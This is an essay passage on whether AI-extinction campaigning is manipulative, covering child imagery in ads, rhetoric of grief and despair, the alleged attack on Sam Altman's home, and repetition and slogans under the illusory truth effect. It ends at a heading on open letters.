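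Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review in Techdirt criticizes the film's balance and accuracy but doesn't object to its use of the baby. She objects that Roher gives Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, the same standing as Yudkowsky, and that he doesn't tell viewers about the extreme positions some of his interviewees have taken elsewhere. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, for example, has called for a 20-year pause. Ostrovsky, by contrast, thinks the film's pessimists have more expertise than its optimists, since the pessimists include a "godfather of AI" and the optimists include a physicist who became famous on Twitter.

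Weiss-Blatt also disputes Leahy's claim in the film that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. She lists consumer protection, anti-discrimination law and several other kinds of law that already apply to AI. A sandwich shop has to obey most of those too, so her list doesn't quite refute him, but Roher could have asked him about those laws. The baby may help explain why viewers don't mind that he didn't. They will forgive a frightened father for believing a doubtful claim that they would expect a reporter to challenge.

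### What a child adds to the argument

If a campaigner shows a man a picture of a girl about his daughter's age and says that AI could kill children like her, the campaigner has given him some real reasons.

The best defence of Sherman's sentence is that it spells out what extinction would mean for one person, his daughter. If humanity dies out, she obviously dies too, but people can accept a statement about humanity without taking in what it means for anyone they know, just as a smoker can accept the statistics on cigarettes without taking in what they mean for him. "Slaughtered" suggests a particular kind of death, which nobody can foresee, but the rest of the sentence follows from the meaning of "extinction".

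Children also have the most years of life to lose. An American five-year-old can expect to live about 74 more years, and a 75-year-old about 12. A one in ten chance of dying now would shorten the child's life by more than seven years on average, and the older person's by just over one.

The child's age makes an even bigger difference to how AI compares with other dangers. Roughly 15 in 100,000 American children between 5 and 14 die each year, so a child who has just turned five has about a 0.15 percent chance of dying before fifteen. If the chance of extinction over those ten years is higher than that, AI is more likely to kill her than everything else put together. For a woman of 45, the threshold is about 4 percent. A parent could therefore think Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent was fifty times too high and still conclude that AI was the greatest threat to a five-year-old's life.

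Not every estimate supports this conclusion. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 0.05 percent a decade, or a third of the child's other risks. The comparison can also mislead. It is striking mainly because young children rarely die of anything, so even a small danger can be the largest one they face.

Parents have duties to their own children that strangers don't have. A man who ignores a loose stair risks hurting himself, but if his toddler uses the stairs, he also wrongs her. So the same facts about AI can give a parent a stronger reason to act than they give her childless neighbour. How much she ought to do depends on what she can do. She can fix a stair herself, but her vote or letter to a legislator is very unlikely to change what happens with AI.

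The strength of this duty is also a reason to be careful about invoking it. Most people think a parent may use force against somebody who is about to kill their child. A parent who takes Sherman's sentence literally and blames a particular company may start to think they are in that position, although attacking its staff would hurt people without making the child any safer. Techdirt quotes a co-founder of Stop AI as saying that the group was driven emotionally by "preventing our loved ones, and all of humanity, from dying". Stop AI expelled him in November 2025, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. One case can't show that talk of loved ones leads to violence, and Sherman publicly begged the man not to hurt anyone.

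### What a child leaves out

The campaigner's picture reminds the man how much he would lose if AI killed his daughter, but it gives him no evidence of how likely that is. The campaigner could show him the same picture whether the chance were one in ten or one in a million. Thinking about the loss may make him neglect the odds.

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, makes a similar complaint about an advert that MIRI had just launched. The preview picture on the campaign's website, *Do not accept*, is a close-up of a girl's eye. rcc is in favour of emotional appeals, but thinks this one stirs up feeling about extinction, which nearly everyone already agrees is bad, and then asks people to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. Others on the forum replied that many people respond better when the feeling comes first and the argument later. There is material for an argument on the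 website, which sets news reports and company documents beside its claims. That helps only the viewers who go and look, and rcc doubts that many will.

An appeal to parents can also turn a disagreement about AI into a question of whether they love their children. Suppose a campaigner asks a mother to sign a petition and she hesitates. "Don't you want her to grow up?" he says. She does, but she thinks the danger is remote, or that a ban would make it worse. She now has to defend herself as a mother before she can discuss AI. If she signs to get rid of the guilt, she has been manipulated, according to the pressure account. Yudkowsky's appeal to the tooth and Roher's to his baby are easier to defend, because both men describe a fear that they or someone close to them feels, and don't ask the audience to prove that it cares.

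### The Daisy advert

Lyndon Johnson's campaign paid to show the Daisy advert only once, on 7 September 1964. In it, a girl muddles her numbers as she counts petals, then a man's countdown replaces her voice and the camera closes in on her eye just before a nuclear explosion. Johnson speaks of "a world in which all of God's children can live", and a narrator asks people to vote for him, but neither man mentions his opponent, Barry Goldwater.

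Tony Schwartz, who helped to make the advert, later wrote that the best political commercials "do not tell the viewer anything". He thought they bring out feelings that people already have, and that the audience already distrusted Goldwater. The advert left out facts that gave voters some grounds for this distrust. Goldwater had voted against the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and he wanted to give NATO's commander more freedom to use small nuclear weapons.

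The girl in Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad gives people a reason to care about nuclear war, but no reason to think Goldwater was more likely than Johnson to start one. Goldwater's campaign could have used almost the same film against Johnson by changing the last few seconds. There is also no good evidence that the ad worked. Johnson won by a landslide, but he was already far ahead in the polls before it aired.

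### Changing the danger

The Daisy advert suggests a test for others, which is whether the image of the child would be just as effective if the danger were trivial or imaginary. The sleeping girl in the invented advert would frighten parents just as much if the voice were talking about phone masts, so she is no evidence that AI is dangerous. Roher's question about having children does rather better on this test, because the answers depend somewhat on the facts. If he had asked radiation scientists whether phone masts had put them off starting a family, nearly all would have said no.

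An advert can fail this test and still be honest. A doctor and an anti-vaccine campaigner can both use a photograph of a sick toddler, and it will probably work for both. The doctor's poster is fair because measles does harm children and she can show it. When a picture fails the test, it is useful to ask what remains without it. Without the girl, the Daisy advert has a countdown, an explosion and a hint about Goldwater. Without the baby, *The AI Doc* would still have several dozen interviews, though Weiss-Blatt disputes some of what people say in them.

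### Experiments on children and identifiable victims

The best-known evidence that a single child moves people comes from a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a hunger charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who read both gave only $1.43.

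Later studies found much smaller effects. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would account for a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They asked about imaginary donations, which may have affected the result, but they also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's pooled results and found signs that researchers had published successes more often than failures.

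Children may have a more general effect. In 2022, Lukas Wolf and colleagues reported eight experiments with 2,054 adults, in which people rated values such as helpfulness as more important after a task that made them think about children. They also found that adults on a shopping street were more likely to give money to a charity unrelated to children when more children were around. The street study is close to a real-life version of the test with the phone masts. Its result is awkward for campaigners because it suggests that children make people more willing to help whatever the cause.

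Becoming a parent seems to do little to make people greener. Gregory Thomas and colleagues (2018) followed people in Britain before and after they had a first child, to see whether they became greener for the child's sake. On the whole they didn't, apart from a small increase in the wish to live more sustainably among those who already cared a lot about the environment.

None of these researchers asked about AI, and most measured generosity or values, so their results don't show whether a picture of a child makes a catastrophe seem more likely. Polls in which messages about children do well don't show this either. Rokia was also a stranger, and an appeal that makes a mother think of her own son may be much stronger. Still, if one child's face has as little effect as the newer results suggest, critics who say such images overwhelm people's reason are probably exaggerating.

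### Children who cannot consent

The girl in the Daisy advert was too young to understand its purpose. Yudkowsky's partner allowed him to print her email, but the email was about her daughter's tooth. Roher's son will grow up having appeared as a baby in a film about the end of the world.

Parents often agree to things on behalf of small children, and this is usually fine if it helps the child or at least does no harm. A campaigning parent can defend using their child's photograph by saying that nothing is better for a child than staying alive. But one more photograph will hardly affect whether governments sign a treaty, and the child may have to live with the picture for years. For most adverts, a picture of a child nobody can identify would work just as well.

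Older children can sometimes speak for themselves. Greta Thunberg was 16 when she told the World Economic Forum to panic, and she had started her protest on her own. An eight-year-old who tells a rally that he doesn't want AI to kill him may be truly frightened, but his fear is evidence of what adults have told him. He is also very hard to answer, because a sceptic who would dispute Paul Christiano's 20 percent estimate on a stage will look like a bully if he disputes it with a child.

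## Is the language of grief and despair manipulative?

Suppose Nora, the campaigner with the leaflets, tells a meeting, "I've been in mourning since the spring." This report of her own grief is honest if she feels it. If she says, "We should all be in mourning", she is inviting her neighbours to grieve too, which makes sense only if the facts warrant grief. If she says, "It's too late to stop this", she is making a claim about the world, which may be false however sad she is.

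It's easy to slide from one of these to another. A neighbour who hears that Nora is in mourning may conclude that it is too late to prevent a catastrophe, although her grief shows only what she believes. Like an appeal to parents, an invitation to grieve can turn into pressure if the speaker adds, "If you aren't crying, you haven't understood".

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

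In the post, Yudkowsky reports despair and asserts that survival is unattainable, but he doesn't ask anyone to stop work. He measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and every doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent, an improvement about 170 times as large in ordinary terms. By this measure, somebody who thinks the situation is almost hopeless has as much reason to work on it as anyone else. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting, Yudkowsky calls the idea ridiculous. He also rejects wailing in the streets and lying to keep people's spirits up.

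The April 1 date made it hard to tell how much of this Yudkowsky meant. In the last exchange, the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling him to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that figures such as "0%" were not literal. The degree of despair also varied within MIRI. Five researchers there had answered the colleague's survey a year earlier, and their estimates of the danger ranged from 66 to 98 percent.

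Gregory Whitfield thinks manipulators keep their intentions deniable, so he might be suspicious of a joke that lets a writer disown a claim. Yudkowsky said he used the joke so that readers who might otherwise panic could choose not to take the claim seriously. That motive was considerate, but the joke left people unsure how seriously he meant an extreme claim. He and Nate Soares did better in 2025, when they said outright that the title of their book was not hyperbole.

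Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments. One forum member said it brought them to tears, and another said it helped convince them to start working on the problem. One admired reply was that the attitude amounted to giving up, whatever the odds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed, but objects that the framing is "demotivating and depressing". In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing player. Most of these readers were arguing with Yudkowsky, which is some evidence that the post hadn't bypassed their reasoning.

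Two years later, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop. Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide shutdown in a 2023 Time article, and his book with Soares followed.

Yudkowsky could have thought survival very unlikely throughout without contradicting himself. But in the 2022 post he argued that even if the most careful companies held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later, and a treaty binding every company would address that problem. A reader who took "unattainable" at face value and gave up in 2022 would have missed the remedy Yudkowsky now campaigns for. The claim that nothing can be done covers every possible remedy, including those the speaker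 has underrated or not thought of, so it needs far more evidence than the claim that the danger is great.

### Mourning a loss that has not happened

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) helps explain why somebody might grieve for humanity even if she expected to die a natural death. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and the species slowly dies out without anyone dying early.

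Scheffler thinks that people in these situations would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose cure is decades away would see little point in the work, and even pleasures such as music might seem hollow. If he is right, people's lives get much of their meaning from strangers who haven't been born yet, and the prospect of extinction harms the living even before any catastrophe happens.

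Susan Wolf, who replies to Scheffler in the same book, doubts that people ought to react this way. Humanity will die out eventually in any case, and most people think the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding has made a mistake. Wolf's doubt seems right about music, which sounds the same whenever humanity ends, but it is less convincing about the cancer researcher, because her work needs future patients.

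Extinction is certain in both of Scheffler's stories. If the chance is one in five, a cure that will arrive in thirty years keeps four-fifths of its expected value, and the researcher has good reason both to be frightened and to go to work. At the odds Yudkowsky gives, almost none of that value is left. So a speaker who thinks the chance is one in five, but talks as if extinction were certain, is asking people to give up more than she thinks they have lost. On Scheffler's view, that would harm them even if AI turned out well.

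This suggests that an uncertain loss calls for fear or resolve, not mourning. The philosopher Robert Gordon argued similarly in the 1980s that people fear what they are unsure about but grieve over what they take to be a fact. A woman whose son is missing at sea is afraid for him, and if she starts to mourn, she has probably concluded that he is dead. Someone who invites an audience to mourn humanity may therefore get them to accept that it is doomed without arguing that it is.

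Mourning too early can also weaken people's attachment to what they might still save. In 1944 the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described "anticipatory grief" in the families of men who had gone to war. One soldier came home to find his wife no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought she had prepared herself for his death so thoroughly that she was no longer attached to him. A campaign against extinction presumably wants people to stay attached to what they could lose.

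But the families of dying patients often grieve for months before the death, and nobody thinks they are confused. Their case is only a partial counterexample, because the loss is nearly certain. A better one comes from extending Michael Cholbi's *Grief* (2022), which is mainly about bereavement. Cholbi holds that people grieve for those in whom they have invested their practical identity, meaning their sense of who they are and what they are living for, and that grief responds to how a death changes the relationship.

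A threat can change a relationship too. Suppose a mother has always assumed she will see her daughter turn forty, and now thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will kill them both first. She has lost an assumption around which she arranged much of her life, though she still has her daughter. Grief seems fitting for the lost assumption, but fear still fits the danger to her daughter. So she can honestly say in public, "I can't take it for granted any more that she'll grow up," and invite other parents to notice a loss they may share. If she said "Our children have no future," she would be telling them that the worst is settled, which she doesn't believe.

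### Does gloom make people act?

The climate scientist Michael Mann argues in *The New Climate War* (2021) that "doomism" has become a greater threat to climate action than outright denial. He says people who think it is too late end up doing as little as people who think there is no problem. He adds that the doomists are wrong on the science, because every tonne of carbon left in the ground limits warming. Critics of Yudkowsky can't make that second point as easily, because extinction can't be partly prevented the way warming can.

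*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a gloomy message against ten other approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants in the gloomy group read that the climate was changing faster than scientists had expected and that worse terrors than rising seas were coming. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Much of the gloomy message's wording closely follows "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 magazine essay by David Wallace-Wells that Mann had attacked as too bleak, so the experiment comes close to a direct test of his charge.

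The researchers then asked everyone about their beliefs, the policies they supported, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, participants could have up to eight real trees planted by picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page of sixty numbers paid for one tree.

The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it appeared to lower support for climate policies among those who already had doubts about climate change.

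Another group wrote a letter to a child under five, who would read it as an adult in about 2055. They described what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave the child a healthy planet. Writing the letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6 percent, the best result on that measure, and it worked on almost everyone except the most convinced sceptics and believers. But it also reduced tree planting.

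The tree-planting result calls for caution because the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, they found that some of the reductions remained, but they could not explain why. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may make one person's effort seem futile, which is close to what Mann believes. But the gloomy text didn't say that nothing could be done, so the experiment tested frightening news more than despair.

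The study was also about climate change, and planting trees has no equivalent in campaigns about superintelligence. Much of what AI campaigners ask for is talk, such as telling a friend or writing to a legislator, and gloomy messages may be good at prompting the easier kinds. Marching in December takes more effort. Policy support matters most to a group that wants a treaty, and the letter did better than gloom on that measure. Gloom may even have put doubters off. A campaign that judged its messages only by how often people shared them would probably still choose gloom. On Klenk's negligence account, that choice would be manipulative if nobody had considered whether the gloom was warranted.

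### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some critics think despair can lead to violence as well as inaction. Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set a gate alight but hurt nobody. Rodriguez, reporting for the Associated Press, writes that Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges.

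There is good evidence that the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman feared AI. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that police found a document on him which, according to the criminal complaint, referred to "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say it listed the names and addresses of AI executives. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* says his online messages hardened until he wrote that "it's time to actually act".

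ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), however, quotes his lawyer as saying that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. Both explanations could be true, since a psychotic person's fears often draw on what he has been reading. No court has yet decided what he did or why.

Others blamed the warnings at once. The NonZero Newsletter quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt read some of the suspect's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

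Krishnan's logic is mistaken. If everyone dies when *anyone* builds superintelligence, killing the head of one company leaves all the others to build it, which is why the book asks for a treaty. Weiss-Blatt's psychological claim is more plausible. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece that makes the same charge, says that he came to see himself as a "crusader" after reading Yudkowsky and others. But many people have read the same warnings and hurt nobody, so the warnings can be at most part of the explanation.

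Despair doesn't explain the case well. Someone who is sure that nothing can be done has no reason to attack anybody, except perhaps revenge, and someone who says "It's time to actually act" thinks there is still time. It is more dangerous to believe that catastrophe is close, that particular people are causing it and that peaceful methods have failed. Campaigners often have grounds for the first two claims. They should be most careful about saying that peaceful methods have failed, which is also the claim that sounds most like despair.

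PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack. The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one of them, but he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. That is reasonable, but this case offers little support for it, because the suspect had found such a movement and it didn't hold him back. PauseAI also called him a "lone individual" too soon. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were still looking for a woman who might have helped him.

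Abrams (2026) calls for calmer language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Campaigners who expect extinction would mislead people if they said something milder, but they can avoid describing executives as murderers and say plainly that violence is wrong and would not work. The blogger Zvi says in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nearly everyone in the movement rejects violence, but that a few people come close to endorsing it and need to change how they talk.

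A warning that helps push an unstable man towards violence is dangerous, and its author may have been reckless, but that doesn't make it manipulative. A newspaper that accurately reports a judge's unpopular ruling may also put the judge at risk. Yudkowsky had considered this problem in "Death with Dignity", where an imaginary questioner asks whether it is wise to speak plainly when doing so may drive fools to desperation. He replies that he had tried for years not to panic people and it hadn't helped, and that humanity's chances are better if people can talk openly, even though some may then do unhelpful things. He also writes that no extreme and unethical act would really save the world, which is the most important point for other people's safety if a reader comes to share his despair.

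## Do slogans and repetition persuade by reasons or by familiarity?

Far more people will see the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies," than will read the book. Someone who sees the title on a placard and later hears it on a podcast learns nothing new about AI the second time, but may find the claim a little more believable. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer because one has heard or seen it before.

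### How repetition makes a statement seem true

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few people would have known the answers. One false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Some statements appeared every time, and people grew surer of these whether they were true or false. Their ratings of the other statements didn't change.

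The usual explanation is that reading a sentence once makes it easier to take in the next time. People learn from experience that statements they take in easily are more often true, so they treat the ease as a sign of truth. They don't notice that this time the ease comes only from having seen the sentence on a quiz two weeks earlier.

In ordinary life, it is sensible to treat familiar claims as more likely to be true. Mikell and Powell (2025) point out in *Illusory implications* that if a claim sounds familiar, somebody has probably asserted it, and people mostly try to say true things. But advertisers can exploit this habit by repeating a misleading claim until customers believe it, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* notes.

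In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, enough for a typical repeated statement to be rated truer than roughly 64 percent of new ones. The effect was only 0.17 for headlines, which resemble campaign messages more than trivia do. It fell to 0.10, and possibly zero, when people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it, though this protection seems to wear off after about two days.

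Each further repetition adds less to how true a claim seems. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed 57 Americans obscure facts up to 27 times in one sitting. A week later, the participants rated the truthfulness of each one from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
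| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

A single earlier viewing raised the rating by 0.62 points. The next eight together added 0.52, and the eighteen after that only 0.09.

### Repetition against what people already believe

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made people more likely to accept statements, even ones that contradicted what they knew. They concluded that people often first judge a statement by how easy it is to process, and consult their memory only if that doesn't settle the matter.

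Repetition has a much larger effect when people judge a statement by how easy it is to process before they consult their memory. Suppose a man has an 80 percent chance of recalling that a certain statement is false. Suppose also that ease alone would make him say "true" 10 percent of the time for a new statement and 30 percent for a repeated one, and that he tosses a coin when neither memory nor ease decides. If he consults his memory first, repetition raises his chance of accepting the falsehood from 11 to 13 percent. If he goes by ease first, repetition raises it from 19 to 37 percent.

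Researchers haven't settled which order is right. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments, with 324 people, that favoured memory first. In one, repetition had less than half as much effect on absurd falsehoods as on true statements, and prior knowledge mattered far more than repetition. Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three more experiments in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. Their results leaned towards Fazio's view but didn't rule out the alternative.

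The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because nobody has a remembered fact that settles whether superintelligence would kill everyone. If the man in the example has nothing to recall, both theories predict the same rise, from 55 to 65 percent. The dispute matters more for a listener who is already sure the idea is ridiculous.

All this evidence comes from subjects other than AI catastrophe. The studies that Ye and colleagues pooled used trivia, headlines, conspiracy theories, political claims and adverts. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* adds rumours, opinions, moral judgements and health information, but neither list includes forecasts. Listeners can't check a forecast of extinction, just as they can't check obscure trivia, but many people dismiss such a forecast at once. A cautious guess is that repetition makes an undecided person slightly more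 receptive but rarely converts a sceptic.

But the effect may spread beyond the repeated words. In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell found that reading one statement changed how true people thought its implications were. For example, they tested whether reading the false statement that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 made people doubt that the shuttle Columbia had broken up in 2003. If the result carries over to AI, someone who keeps hearing that everyone will die may start to doubt a company's assurance that its next model is safe, without hearing any argument about that company.

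### ControlAI's plan for pervasive awareness

Campaigners repeat themselves for different purposes. Suppose one of Nora's neighbours promised to write to his representative and then forgot. If she puts a second leaflet through his door, she is reminding him of reasons he has already accepted. She also repeats herself when she takes the same leaflet to the next street, but the readers there are seeing it for the first time.

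Suppose a woman on that street asks why a computer program would kill anyone, and Nora just repeats the slogan, that week and every week after, instead of giving her a reason. If the woman comes to agree, it will be because the claim has grown familiar. On Massimo Renzo's account, this could be manipulation even if the claim is true, because Nora would have led her to believe it for the wrong reason.

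ControlAI wants what it calls "pervasive awareness" of extinction risk. Miotti and colleagues argue that governments won't accept the drawbacks of a ban unless the pressure on them seems to be "coming from many places", because politicians ignore a demand from one small faction. Much of the plan involves reaching new people. The group has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and it reports that most had never had extinction risk explained to them or heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

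The advertising plan involves much more repetition. With $50 million a year, ControlAI could show its adverts to every American adult about three times, to a tenth of adults about 30 times each, or to a twentieth about 60 times each. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, a common rule of thumb in marketing. They expect some benefit even after hundreds of viewings, but acknowledge that academic research doesn't support this.

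If Hassan and Barber's results apply here, the sixtieth viewing will barely strengthen people's belief. Miotti and colleagues mainly hope it will make people more likely to raise the subject in conversation or change their vote. That is closer to reminding people than to wearing them down, and is reasonable if the danger deserves the attention. Repetition could also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview that repeated the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty up to seven times. The more often readers saw the claim, the more they suspected somebody was trying to persuade them, and the less they trusted the speaker.

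Miotti and colleagues also expect most people to grasp the basic danger intuitively and leave the details to experts. People get most of their medical beliefs by trusting experts, which works well when the experts agree. AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so viewers who intend to rely on them need to know about the disagreement.

### One message from many voices

ControlAI reached few people through its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its videos there received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Miotti and colleagues count 14 collaborations with creators, some paid and some free.

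Other groups support creators too. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, requires fellows to devote 60 percent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. They can meet the quota with videos about jobs, and one fellow who mostly makes such videos has an audience that might otherwise never hear from the movement.

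Hearing a claim from several people is normally better evidence than hearing it from one, but only if they reached it independently. Suppose a viewer thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, and that each well-informed person who independently endorses it doubles the odds. Five such people should raise her estimate to about 24 percent. If all five are repeating one organisation's view, they should raise it only to about 2 percent.

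People are bad at noticing whether sources that agree are independent. In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil published experiments in which people read several news articles that agreed with one another. Readers were about as confident in the articles' shared claim when all the articles relied on one original source as when each had its own.

A creator who accepts money may still have thought the matter through. His agreement counts for something if he would have turned the work down had he thought the message was false. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, wrote that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of opinions. That is a respectable reason to run the episode, but a viewer who took it as a sign that Green expects extinction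 would be wrong. A sponsorship notice would not correct the mistake unless Green also gave his own view.

The same problem can arise with lawmakers. About 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to send more than 200,000 messages to their representatives. The messages come from real people who presumably mean what they say, so they are good evidence of what some voters want. They are much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, since many of the senders learned about the danger from ControlAI.

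### The case for slogans, and a test

Public causes need slogans because someone who sees a placard from a bus has only a few seconds to read it, which is too short for a whole argument. She can also learn from a slogan that there is an argument to look for. "Smoking kills" leaves out how many smokers die of it and after how many years, yet hardly anyone thinks it manipulative.

The comparison with smoking only partly helps campaigners. Doctors largely agree about cigarettes, so a smoker loses little if he never looks beyond the slogan, but two AI researchers may give estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of a thousand. When a claim is that disputed, its slogan should state it accurately, including anything the claim depends on, and a listener who wants the argument should be able to find it easily.

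"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" does fairly well as a slogan. It makes the deaths conditional on somebody building something, and the argument is readily available in the book. But someone new to the subject can't tell what "it" is, and the title doesn't mention that the book limits its claim to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. The bigger risk is that people will remember only "everyone dies". That is a prophecy, and it hides the book's main point, which is that governments can prevent the deaths. Ye and colleagues found no sign that a paraphrase benefits less from repetition than the exact words do, so a careless version may also benefit each time the careful one is repeated.

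"Pause AI" is a demand, so it can't be true or false, and repetition can't make it seem truer. Repetition might make people like it more, since they tend to grow fond of neutral things they meet often. The slogan is too broad a description of what the group PauseAI wants, because the group would halt only the development of the most advanced systems, not translation apps. It is also too mild, because the halt would have no fixed end. Anyone who searches for the slogan will quickly find these details.

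The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 is the most carefully worded of the three. It calls extinction a risk that deserves priority but doesn't predict it. However, it contains no argument or estimate of the odds, and it persuades in large part because scientists and company heads signed it. A campaigner who quotes it accurately tells people what the signatories endorsed. If she shortens it to "experts say AI will kill us", she attributes to them a forecast that many of them never made.

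One of the videos ControlAI made with creators is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title is inaccurate because nothing one viewer does in 17 seconds is at all likely to decide whether humanity survives. The word "could" makes the title hard to call false, but the promise is still unreasonable.

Campaigners who worry about persuading by familiarity could repeat a question instead of a claim. Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make headlines phrased as questions seem truer, and that people who have to judge a claim when they first see it are less swayed by seeing it again. A poster that asked "Would superintelligence kill us?" might therefore draw attention to the subject without making one answer feel familiar. But it would probably be weaker, and a campaigner who is nearly certain of the answer might feel she was hiding it.

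### Repeated denials

Reassuring slogans can benefit from familiarity too. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between true and false statements in how much they gained from repetition, so the effect doesn't favor whichever side is right. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call people who warn about AI "doomers", and David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Mikell and Powell describe earlier experiments in which reading a statement made people rate its contradiction as less true. Someone who has often heard that the danger is science fiction may therefore find the next warning less believable for that reason alone.

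According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, repetition reliably makes statements seem truer only when people judge them alongside unfamiliar ones. If so, a slogan benefits from being better known than its rivals, and two equally familiar slogans should have little advantage over each other. Each side therefore has a reason to keep repeating its slogan as long as the other does, even if neither has anything new to say.

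## Are open letters evidence or social pressure?

An open letter puts many names under one claim. If a thousand people who build AI are worried about superintelligence, someone who can't judge the argument for herself has good reason to take notice, because their worry is some evidence about AI. She may also take notice because a prince signed, or because she doesn't like to disagree with so many people, but those reasons may sway her without giving her any evidence.

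### Four letters

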